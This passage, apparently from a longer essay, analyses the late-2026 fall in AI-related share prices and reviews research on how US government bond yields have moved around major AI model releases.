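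Taboga compares the episode with July 2026, when another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Like R1, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, but its price was much nearer to theirs. The S&P 500 again lost 1.5%, while Nvidia lost only 4.6%. Moonshot's Chinese rivals Zhipu AI and MiniMax lost the most, falling 35% and 17%. Investors seem to have treated R1 as news about how many chips AI needs and Kimi K3 as news about competition between labs. The comparison is rough, because chip shares were already falling in July 2026 and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Share prices reacted almost immediately this time, as one would expect if investors had been watching Chinese releases more closely since January 2025.

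## The fall in AI shares from October to December 2026

Nvidia's shares recovered most of their DeepSeek loss within a month, but the fall that began in October 2026 lasted more than six weeks and reached almost every kind of AI share. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite was up as much as 18.7% for the year in October, but on 20 November it was down 2.7% for the year. By the close on 4 December it had regained about a third of the loss. AI models kept improving quickly during these weeks, so the fall is a useful test of whether investors price the technology or the profits from it.

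### The slump in June

Chip shares had already lost more than $1 trillion in early June, according to Tech Times' *AI Chip Stock Selloff Erased $1 Trillion* (2026). The chipmaker Broadcom had reported higher AI revenue than expected, but its forecast disappointed analysts, and strong May hiring figures had revived fears of higher interest rates.

A second fall followed on 22 June, when Amazon and Alphabet each dropped about 5%. Associated Press' *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026) reports that investors were asking whether AI could ever earn enough to justify its cost. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026 and increasingly needed outside money. Alphabet was raising $80 billion by selling shares, and Amazon had sold $54 billion of bonds in March.

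AI shares then recovered and reached a record on 6 October, more than 500% above their level when ChatGPT came out, according to the analyst Jim Bianco in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026). Investors had therefore already faced doubts about returns and fears of higher rates before the autumn, and had set them aside in the summer.

### From cancelled listings to a market-wide fall

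| Date | News | Market move |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | | Nasdaq Composite at a record |
| 9 October | Data-centre company Firmus cancels its share sale | |
| 29 October | Growth in Google's search advertising slows | Alphabet −13%, its worst day ever |
| 30 October | Intel forecasts a long slowdown in PC sales | Intel −29%, its worst day ever |
| 5 November | Investors react to election votes against data centres | S&P 500 −4.4% |
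| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading | S&P 500 −2.0%, its sixth fall in a row |
| 20 November | Reuters reports an investigation into Nvidia's accounting | Nvidia −14%, Nasdaq Composite −5.3% |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as chief executive | AI shares rebound |
| 4 December | Reports say OpenAI's revenue has stalled | Nvidia −7.8%, Nasdaq Composite −2.4% |

The first sign of trouble was investors' refusal to buy new shares in data-centre companies. SB Energy, which SoftBank backs, paused its presentations to investors in late September, after regulators asked further questions and investors doubted its valuation of about $60 billion and its reliance on OpenAI as a customer. Firmus, an Australian company, sought a valuation of $30.4 billion, about three times the valuation private investors had accepted in August. It had built only about 4% of its planned capacity,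 according to 杨 in *英伟达支持的Firmus取消IPO，AI数据中心融资遇冷*. Firmus cut its price from A$11 a share to as little as A$8 before cancelling its share offering.

Firmus's underwriters had tried an unusual measure of value. They added the debt the company would have in a year to the value of its shares, then divided the total by the operating profit expected in two years. A delay in getting permits or electricity would postpone that profit. In the same week, Oracle's large "Lighthouse" data-centre project fell behind schedule.

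In Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*, Brad Conger, the chief investment officer of Hirtle & Co., described how the selling spread. Investors first moved from small data-centre companies to chipmakers, which seemed safer, then to large cloud companies such as Amazon and Alphabet, and eventually sold those too. The dates fit this account only loosely, since Alphabet had its worst day a week before the main index of chip shares fell by as much as 11.2% on 5 November.

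Shares recovered just as abruptly in late November. On 25 November the S&P 500 fell by as much as 3.2% but finished only 0.3% lower (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026*, 2026). Two days later it completed its best week in more than a year (Troise, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026), though it was still on course for its worst November since 2008 (Reuters, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite's gain for the year shrank from 6.7% on 1 December to 4.1% on 4 December.

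### How much different companies lost

In the next table, the figures for CoreWeave come from FX168's *AI股崩盘只是开始？* (2026), those for Intel and Micron from Mackintosh's *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (2026), and those for Nvidia and the two indexes from Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026).

| Company or index | Fall | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | more than 73% | Earlier high to 17 November |
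| Oracle | about 70% | September 2025 to 4 December 2026 |
| Intel | 64% | 2026 high to 20 November |
| Micron | 53% | 2026 high to 20 November |
| Nvidia | 47.5% | 6 October to 20 November |
| Nasdaq Composite | 17.9% | 6 October to 20 November |
| S&P 500 | 11.6% | 6 October to 20 November |

Nvidia alone lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value. The Oracle figure is the fall from about $328, on the day the shares jumped in 2025, to the close on 4 December 2026, which was the first below $100 since May 2023. Much of that fall came in 2025, when investors first worried about Oracle's spending.

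Apart from Alphabet's one-day fall in October, the largest technology companies held up better. During trading on 5 November, Nvidia was down 8–9%, while Alphabet was down 2%, Amazon 2.5% and Meta 3.4%. The last three have large businesses that would survive a slowdown in AI spending.

Mackintosh compares these losses with those of 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. Between their highs that year and the end of December, Intel lost 60%, Micron 63% and Nvidia 62%. The resemblance is close, but he chose well-known technology companies that still exist, and a recession followed the crash of 2000. Investors in 2026 had also moved much of their money into other shares instead of leaving the stock market, and healthcare shares had risen 24% since late April.

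### Interest rates, debt and oil

Higher interest rates do not appear to explain the fall in AI shares. They reduce the present value of distant profits, but the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 5.36%, a 24-year high reached in the same week as the Nasdaq Composite's record, to 5.02% on 4 December. If the discount rate of the fast-growing company in the first section's example had fallen by the same 0.34 percentage points, from 10% to 9.66%, the company would have become about 6% more valuable. For the company to lose as much of its value as Nvidia did, its discount rate would have had to rise from 10% to more than 14%.

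Government bond yields are only part of the discount rate, though. Investors may have demanded much more compensation for risk, and some bought bonds with the money from their AI shares, which would itself have pushed yields down. Comparing the Nasdaq Composite's moves on three bad days with those of the Dow Jones index, which includes fewer technology companies, helps to separate the two causes.

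| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Dow Jones | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | −2.3% | −2.2% | Investors expect further rises |
| 20 November | −5.3% | −1.9% | Investors buy bonds |
| 4 December | −2.4% | −0.8% | Ten-year yield falls |

Interest rates probably explain much of the fall on 19 November. The US Federal Reserve published minutes showing that almost all its officials thought another rate increase would be appropriate in December. Shares in every sector fell, with consumer and healthcare companies among the biggest fallers, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026). But on 4 December, AI shares fell even though weak hiring figures led traders to expect two rate rises in 2027 instead of three.

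Federal Reserve officials also warned that AI was adding to inflation. On 19 November Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, said that data-centre construction and spending by consumers who expect to become richer could overheat the economy. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said the build-out was pushing up prices. These warnings were about inflation rather than share prices, and they came six weeks after shares peaked. But they point to a difficulty for AI investors, because faster building makes the central bank more likely to make borrowing expensive.

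Companies' borrowing costs fit the early part of the sell-off better than bond yields do, because the sell-off started with the companies that borrow most. Firmus had about $30 billion of debt, roughly six times the annual profit it forecast, so each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost it about $300 million a year, or 6% of that profit.

Debt also magnifies the effect of lost confidence on share prices. At A$11 a share, Firmus's shares and debt would together have been worth about $60 billion, split roughly equally. If investors had cut their valuation of the whole business by 25%, to $45 billion, lenders would still have been owed $30 billion and the shares would have lost half their value. This helps explain why CoreWeave's shares fell so much more than Nvidia's. On 5 November the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record, according to Reuters'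 *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

*"How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?"* (Ma, 2026) quotes an investor who wondered in mid-October whether rates had reached "the breaking point" or would have to rise another 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points first. Ten-year yields fell instead, but AI shares still fell much further. High rates affect companies with a delay, as they refinance old loans and seek funding for new buildings, so the damage could have continued after yields peaked.

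Oil is a weaker explanation for the fall. The price of Brent crude has swung between about $72 and $114 a barrel since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, and expensive oil adds to inflation and so to interest rates. But shares did not consistently fall when oil rose, or rise when it fell. Oil rose nearly 5% on 1 December and the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.3%, while on 4 December both fell.

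### Spending, prices and OpenAI's revenue

The results published in late October gave investors new reasons to doubt that AI spending would be profitable. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that Alphabet's growth in search advertising slowed, partly because people were using its "AI mode", and that Amazon's free cash flow dropped steeply and its revenue was lower than analysts expected. Alphabet's shares had their record fall immediately after its report, which is good evidence that these results mattered.

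The fall in prices for model use is harder to date. Conger said that prices had come down considerably and had made investors less confident since June, because lower prices suggested that demand was not unlimited. But AI shares rose to a record between June and October, so lower prices can't have triggered the sell-off by themselves. They may have worried investors more once they saw weak results.

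Price cuts can reduce a lab's profit even when demand is growing. Suppose a lab earns $100 from its customers and pays $60 for computing. If it cuts prices by 30% and customers use 30% more, revenue falls to $91 and the computing bill rises to $78. The lab's margin shrinks from $40 to $13, unless it can serve each request with fewer chips. This could explain why Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's state pension fund, could point to rising rents for old AI chips as a sign of strong demand while the companies using those chips were disappointing investors.

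OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Customers had responded weakly to its latest model, GPT-6.2. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in Tokyo after the Wall Street Journal reported the shortfall.

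Oracle, whose order backlog depends heavily on OpenAI, fell more than 9% in New York that day. *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (自由時報, 2026) links the fall to fears that Oracle could not recover the cost of its data centres or support its debts. Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, said that relying on OpenAI could prove one of the worst decisions in business history (Phillips, 2026, *'One of the Worst Decisions in Business History,' Says 'Big Short' Investor*). Oracle had tried to calm such fears two weeks earlier by declaring itself fully funded (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle Stock Is Now Down Almost 70% From its Peak*). That statement addressed whether Oracle could build the data centres, but investors on 4 December were worried about who would pay to use them.

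Missing the target did not rule out fast growth over a longer period. In Peterson's main setting, OpenAI's sales pace grows by 49% a year from $24 billion in March, reaching about $31 billion by the end of November. OpenAI was well ahead of that path, but investors who had expected it to meet its own target had reason to lower their forecasts.

### The election and Nvidia

In the midterm elections on 3 November, voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centres. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, describes a rally the next day, while Reuters describes a broad sell-off in technology shares that the largest cloud companies escaped. On 5 November nearly all AI shares fell, and the Nasdaq Composite entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from its recent peak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off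 in months*).

The election gave investors a reason to expect less data-centre construction. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, estimated that at least 10% of planned AI data centres would never be built. He expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, although he still forecast spending of more than $1 trillion in 2027.

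CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on 5 November, even though a shortage of new data centres could let companies that already own some charge more. Investors seem to have cared more about the growth CoreWeave might lose. Reuters reports that the shares had lost at least half their value since 6 October, but only about 20% in the two days after the election, which implies that they had already fallen by more than a third before the vote.

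News that Nvidia's board would investigate Huang's personal conduct broke around 8 November, after the Nasdaq Composite had entered its correction, and he resigned soon afterwards. The scandal therefore can't have started the sell-off, though it probably deepened it. In *The AI Bubble* (2026), the economist Dean Baker ranks Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy as the least important of several causes, and gives more weight to the legal risk from Nvidia chips that reached China.

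Huang's departure also mattered to other AI companies because Nvidia had been paying for part of the boom through investments and computing deals. In *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, was expected to cut back on such deals. Companies that relied on Nvidia for money would suffer if she did. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the AI industry, but this argument doesn't depend on his doubts about the technology.

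Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November even though the company had just raised its revenue forecast for 2027. The report of an accounting investigation came out the same day, and investors have good reason to discount strong figures if they are less sure the figures are right. AI shares rallied when Huang returned on Monday 23 November but fell on each of the next two days.

Lawmakers continued to press Huang over the suspected diversion of chips to China, and Nvidia fell more than 3% on 2 December after some said his explanations still had not convinced them (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues*, 2026). On 4 December the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia was expected to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report. Nvidia also fell that day, possibly because of Semafor's report, the Senate hearing the day before or OpenAI's revenue. SoftBank's shares had already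 reversed in Tokyo before New York opened, which suggests that OpenAI's revenue was enough to start the selling.

### Falling shares and improving models

Investors could sell AI shares without doubting that AI was improving. Three days before the rout of 5 November, Anthropic had told investors that AI might soon greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October. If OpenAI's stayed near $50 billion, the two labs' combined run-rate grew by about 8% that month. The labs count revenue differently, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that OpenAI was losing ground to a competitor more than that customers were losing interest in AI.

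AI's success hurt some companies. Alphabet's AI answers slowed the growth of its search advertising. Intel expected weaker PC sales, partly because data centres had driven up the price of memory chips. Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management told Reuters he had no doubt that AI would eventually change the world, but that this did not justify the price of every AI share.

If investors had expected AI companies to keep 20% of the economic gains from AI and then lowered that to 10%, the companies' value would halve even though the total gains stayed the same. A delay could have a similar effect. At a discount rate of 15%, pushing all of a company's future profits back by two years cuts its value by 24%, and a delay of about four and a half years cuts it by 47%, roughly what Nvidia lost. Investors who came to expect such a delay would have become noticeably more sceptical about near-term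 transformative AI, while those who only lowered the share they expected companies to keep would not have changed their minds about it. The share price alone isn't enough to tell which happened, but most of the news in these weeks concerned profits, financing and construction rather than what the models could do.

### Did the fundamentals change?

Conger said of AI spending on 24 November, "I don't think a single fundamental part of the story has changed." He thought investors had gradually recognised that their expectations were too high and then gave up together in the week of Anthropic's debut. O'Brien, the Wyoming trustee, did not think there was an AI bubble yet. He said nobody can know when AI will produce its full economic value, so nobody can have much confidence in AI share prices, and large swings are to be expected.

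Nvidia's raised forecast supports them, as does the lack of any single event that could explain the whole fall. But Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard warned on 18 November that strong demand, high capital spending and growing profits were poor grounds for comfort, because investors made almost the same case early in the dot-com crash. Nvidia's profits, for instance, can look healthy until its customers cut their spending.

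The claim that nothing had changed was also too strong, even in November. By then Alphabet had reported slower growth in its main business, the election had made data centres harder to build, and small data-centre companies had lost access to the stock market. The claim became harder to defend on 4 December, when investors learned that one of the industry's most important customers had not grown for two months.

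## Government bond yields around AI model releases

Yields on US government bonds have tended to fall around the release of new AI models. Under standard theory, interest rates should rise if investors come to expect transformative AI. Bond prices depend largely on how much people value money in the distant future compared with money today, which transformative AI should change a great deal. They are also much less ambiguous evidence than the prices of AI shares, because government bonds pay the same amount whether or not any AI company succeeds. A fall in AI shares may mean that investors doubt the technology, or only that they doubt OpenAI's revenue or Oracle's ability to pay its debts.

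### How growth and extinction risk affect interest rates

A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys the bond at today's price and keeps it until the final payment. The yield falls when the price rises. An ordinary US Treasury bond pays a fixed number of dollars, so investors want a higher yield if they expect inflation. Payments on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) rise with consumer prices, so their yield is close to a real interest rate, the return after inflation.

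*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023; last revised June 2026) explains why real rates should respond to beliefs about AI. Its core argument is a standard one about saving.

Consider a household deciding whether to save one more dollar for a year. It gives up what the dollar would buy today and receives 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. At the going rate, the two must be worth the same to the household:

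u′(C₀) = (1 − δ) × e^(−ρ) × (1 + r) × E[u′(C₁)]

C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next year, and u′ is the value of one extra dollar of consumption. E is the average over all the ways next year might turn out. ρ (rho) is impatience, and δ (delta) is the chance that humanity dies out during the year.

An extra dollar matters less to people who already consume a lot. A common assumption is that its value equals C^(−γ), where γ (gamma) also measures risk aversion. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. If consumption grows by g on average, with variance V, the equation becomes approximately:

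r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²V

- Impatience raises the interest rate, because impatient people need a larger reward for saving.
- Growth raises it, because people who expect to be rich have little reason to save.
- Extinction risk raises it too, because nobody will be there to spend the savings.
- Uncertainty lowers it, because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes.

Chow and colleagues illustrate the formula with γ = 1 and impatience of 1% a year. The real rate is then 2% if growth is 1%, and 31% if growth is 30%, their benchmark for AI that goes well. A yearly extinction risk of 1% would add about one percentage point to the rate. Investors who expect explosive growth and those who expect disaster should therefore both push rates up, but they would disagree about what shares are worth.

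Greater uncertainty about growth, by contrast, can lower real rates substantially. With γ = 2, raising the standard deviation of next year's growth from 2% to 10% lowers the real rate by about 1.9 percentage points. Chow and colleagues also discuss cases in which growth has no effect on real rates. If AI brings new products that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable to them even as they get richer. The same is true if people care only about keeping up with their neighbours and everyone gets richer together.

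### Evidence from other countries

Earlier studies often found little connection between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues think this is partly because researchers estimated expected inflation from past inflation. They instead measured real rates using inflation-linked bonds. For a wider group of up to 89 countries, they subtracted professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. They also adjusted for default risk.

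When expected growth over the next ten years rose by one percentage point, the ten-year real rate rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates. The data also contain nothing like transformative AI. To reduce noise, Chow and colleagues excluded changes in expected growth of more than half a point between surveys, although including them did not reverse the result. Applying this relationship to a jump of almost 30 points relies heavily on the theory being right.

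The evidence on extinction is less direct. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but little comparable evidence exists for whole economies.

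### What yields imply about AI timelines

In their original January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low real rates on 30-to-50-year bonds that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Halperin still held roughly this view in an interview on 31 March 2026. According to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the 30-year real yield that day was 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but within its historical range. Halperin said markets did not seem to be predicting another industrial revolution "with any strong degree of confidence". He added that a belief in 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

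His qualification about confidence matters. The new calculations in the next table use the formula above and assume γ = 1, a real rate of 2% without transformative AI, and a rate of 31% once growth reaches 30%.

| Chance of 30% growth | 10-year real yield, if it would start in year 5 | 30-year real yield, if it would start in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
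| 50% | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 16.5% | 11.7% |

A modest chance of explosive growth raises the 30-year yield only slightly, because the bond's price is an average over the possible futures, weighted by their probability. A promise of $100 in 30 years is worth $54.90 today without explosive growth, and about $3 if explosive growth begins in year 20. A 20% chance of the latter lowers the price to $44.50, which raises the yield by only 0.7 percentage points because the loss is spread over 30 years. A 20% chance of extinction before the bond pays out would have almost the same effect.

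The 30-year yield in March was therefore consistent with investors seeing either a one-in-five chance of explosive growth by the mid-2040s or no chance at all, since government borrowing or many other things could have added 0.7 points. Low yields are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect transformative AI soon, but much weaker evidence about whether they think it possible.

### Yields fall around AI releases

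The level of a bond yield reflects everything investors care about, so changes around AI news should give a cleaner signal of their expectations about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures these changes. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these labs because their models most consistently ranked near the top of the Arena leaderboard.

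On average, yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a model's release. Yields declined on both ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi note that some outsiders had early access to the models. The evaluator METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 seven days early. Such access could explain some movement in the final week before a release, but it less convincingly explains a decline that began two or three weeks before.

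Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so the falls might be a coincidence. To check this, Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test. They drew 30 random trading days, with the same number in each year as in the actual release calendar, and calculated how yields moved around those days. They repeated this 5,000 times. If few of the random calendars produce a change as extreme as the one around the actual releases, chance is an unlikely explanation.

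The permutation test assumes that labs' release dates are random within each year. But a lab might rush out a model after a competitor's release, so Andrews and Farboodi also ran a time-shift test, which keeps the real release dates and shifts the yield record forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the probability of results this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected because testing many bonds makes a chance result more likely. Researchers commonly look for a probability below 5%.

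| Releases | Permutation test, 15 days either side | Permutation test, 30 days either side | Time-shift test, 15 days either side | Time-shift test, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 "good news" releases | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 "bad news" releases | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

Across all 30 releases, there is fairly strong evidence that yields fell over the shorter window. The evidence that they were still lower after six weeks is weaker, since chance could produce that result more than one time in eight.

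### Sorting the releases into good and bad news

Because a new model can also disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate good news from bad. They tracked the median forecast of when a single AI system will pass a demanding set of tests, including a conversation with a hostile examiner and physical tasks with a robot. A release counted as good news if the forecast date moved earlier in the 15 trading days before and after it, and as bad news if the date moved later.

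Yields fell mainly around the 17 good-news releases and showed no clear change around the other 13. Over the shorter window, the ten-year TIPS yield also tended to fall most when forecasters brought their date forward most, with a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). This makes the result less likely to be a coincidence, because chance movements in yields would probably not track changes in AI forecasts.

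Other events could still have affected both AI forecasts and bond yields. The windows around Google's and OpenAI's releases of 30 and 31 January 2025 include the day DeepSeek's model caused chip shares to plunge, which could have changed AI forecasts and also led nervous investors to buy bonds. GPT-4 and the first Claude were released on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any one date barely changed the size of the effect, but leaving out certain pairs or groups of three made it statistically insignificant. The result also held for long-term bonds after Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

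Another problem is the number of releases. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, and every trading day that year was within six weeks of at least one of them. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but 2025 had no weeks far from a release to compare with.

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses three-day windows to measure changes in the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. The paper estimates this rate from bond prices in four ways. The estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points around roughly 30 AI releases in the first half of the 2020s, or about one basis point per release. The direction agrees with Andrews and Farboodi, but the much smaller size suggests either that investors react slowly or that much of the movement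 in the longer windows has other causes. Part of the gap may also exist because Christensen and Rudebusch remove the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds, which can fall on AI news too.

### From interest rates to growth expectations

To work out what investors might have learned, Andrews and Farboodi used forward rates, the future interest rates implied by today's yields. If a 10-year bond yields 2% and a 20-year bond yields 2.5%, the implied rate for the second decade is about 3% a year. Andrews and Farboodi looked at years 11 to 20 because they assumed AI would affect long-run growth only after an initial transition. Around the average release, these real forward rates fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with their usual movement.

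If impatience stays the same, the formula for the interest rate leaves three possible causes: slower expected growth, a lower chance of extinction and more uncertainty. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, uncertainty about long-run growth builds up over time and should lower distant forward rates more than near ones. They found almost no such pattern, which leaves growth and extinction:

−0.098 = γ × (change in expected growth) + (change in yearly extinction risk)

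Andrews and Farboodi set γ to 2. If extinction risk did not change, expected annual growth must have fallen by 0.098 / 2 = 0.049 percentage points. If expected growth did not change, annual extinction risk must have fallen by 0.098 percentage points. In this model, "extinction" can also stand for a future so abundant that money no longer matters, because bonds would be worthless to their owners either way.

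Both answers are hard to believe. Faster AI progress should raise investors' growth expectations, or at least not lower them, yet yields fell most when progress looked fastest. A release that brings general AI closer also seems unlikely to make investors worry less about extinction, although each new model may have reassured them that AI was under control.

The sizes are also implausible. Multiplied by 30 releases, the fall in expected growth comes to 1.47 percentage points a year, which is most of the growth that a rich country normally expects. The fall in extinction risk comes to 2.93 points a year, so investors would have had to start out believing the yearly risk was at least 2.93%. By the same formula, that risk alone would have added almost three points to long-term real rates, but the ten-year real yield at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%.

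Bond prices also provide some direct evidence that a change in extinction risk alone doesn't explain the moves in yields. Extinction would make ordinary bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in that risk should not affect their relative price. But long-term ordinary bonds became slightly more valuable relative to TIPS around releases, which suggests that investors also expected lower long-run inflation.

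### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The calculation above treats the economy as one household that receives the average gain from AI. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, argues that the average can mislead. Suppose workers consume $60 and shareholders $40 of an economy's $100. AI raises the total to $120, but shareholders consume $70 of it and workers only $50. If workers are the main buyers of safe bonds, they will want to save for the years when they will have less to spend, and will accept a lower yield even though the economy has grown by 20%.

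In Maresca's model, as described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), instead predicts that interest rates rise as people race to accumulate wealth before AI arrives. Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If both outcomes are possible, the direction of yields alone cannot show whether investors expect faster growth. Maresca's explanation also depends on who sets bond prices, and banks, pension funds and foreign governments buy a large share of US government debt.

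The economist Ricardo Caballero also starts from the wealthy, who save a larger part of what they receive. If AI makes shareholders richer, they save more, and their demand for investments pushes interest rates down. This explanation is more hopeful because workers need not lose anything. But it requires shareholders to feel richer when a model comes out, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares. Some of the gains may instead have gone to the owners of private labs, whose value nobody can observe from day to day.

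Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that AI could make government debt safer because faster growth raises tax revenue quickly while much public spending barely changes. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and could lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points. An extra 0.5 points would hold federal debt to about 124% of GDP in 2055, compared with 172% in the official baseline.

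By that arithmetic, a 10-basis-point fall in yields requires only about 0.014 points of extra growth. Investors could push yields down that much after AI releases without believing in transformative AI. The estimate depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue, and Kung and colleagues point out that Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

Other markets give this fiscal explanation little support. If investors had begun to see the government as safer, the cost of insuring its debt against default should have fallen, but it showed no clear pattern around the releases. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell along with government yields after good news. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between the two should have widened. But AI may also have made corporate bonds safer, which would hide the effect.

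Lower expected inflation may have played a part. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, has argued that AI will hold down prices, so investors might expect the Fed to keep interest rates lower. But the Fed has little influence on real interest rates more than ten years ahead, and these fell too.

The type of model may also matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, but rose around the release of open-weight models. The evidence is strongest for the difference between the two groups. The rise after open-weight releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

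Björkegren's finding fits the inequality explanations fairly well. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition is likely to pass more of the gains to customers and less to shareholders. The finding is harder to reconcile with the fiscal explanation, because the government should collect more tax whichever kind of model makes the economy grow. Extinction risk is another possible explanation, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, but there is no sign that bond traders were thinking about this.

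None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the news may not really have been bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the others. But that probability was already above 95% from late 2023, so almost all of this evidence comes from the first year or so of the sample.

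### What a 5% yield means in December 2026

The ten-year Treasury yield of 5.02% on 4 December 2026 is nominal, so it includes expected inflation. If investors expect prices to rise by 2.5% a year, the real yield is about 2.5%, close to the 2.75% that Halperin cited for 30-year bonds in March.

Yields could be at that level without investors believing in transformative AI. Matthew Klein points out in his newsletter, The Overshoot, that real yields were meaningfully higher at the start of the 1990s productivity boom and rose further during it. Expensive oil and the prospect of further Federal Reserve rate rises have pushed nominal yields up in 2026. Real rates have also risen across the advanced economies, according to Haver Analytics' *The Real Rate Has Turned* (2026), so American causes cannot fully explain the rise.

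AI probably caused some of the increase, though not necessarily through beliefs about the distant future. Barclays, cited by a Reuters columnist, expects rising productivity and heavy capital spending to keep real rates higher. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres compete with the government for savings, which raises interest rates even if the data centres later lose money. A moderate boom could also explain the increase. Wachter and Wachter infer from capital spending that managers expect AI to speed up growth, and if γ is 1, each extra percentage point of annual growth would add one percentage point to the real rate.

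Christensen and Rudebusch tried to explain why estimates of the natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. News about government deficits accounts for about a fifth of the increase, and Federal Reserve meetings account for none of it. AI releases lowered the rate. They call the increase a puzzle, and caution that the period they studied is short and that they may have missed important dates.

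Investors may have raised their expectations of AI gradually, on days when no lab released anything. In the simple model, a one-in-ten chance of explosive growth within five years would add 0.8 percentage points to the ten-year real yield, nearly the whole increase since 2020. But larger government deficits or more corporate borrowing could add just as much.

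## AI shares as insurance against losing income to AI

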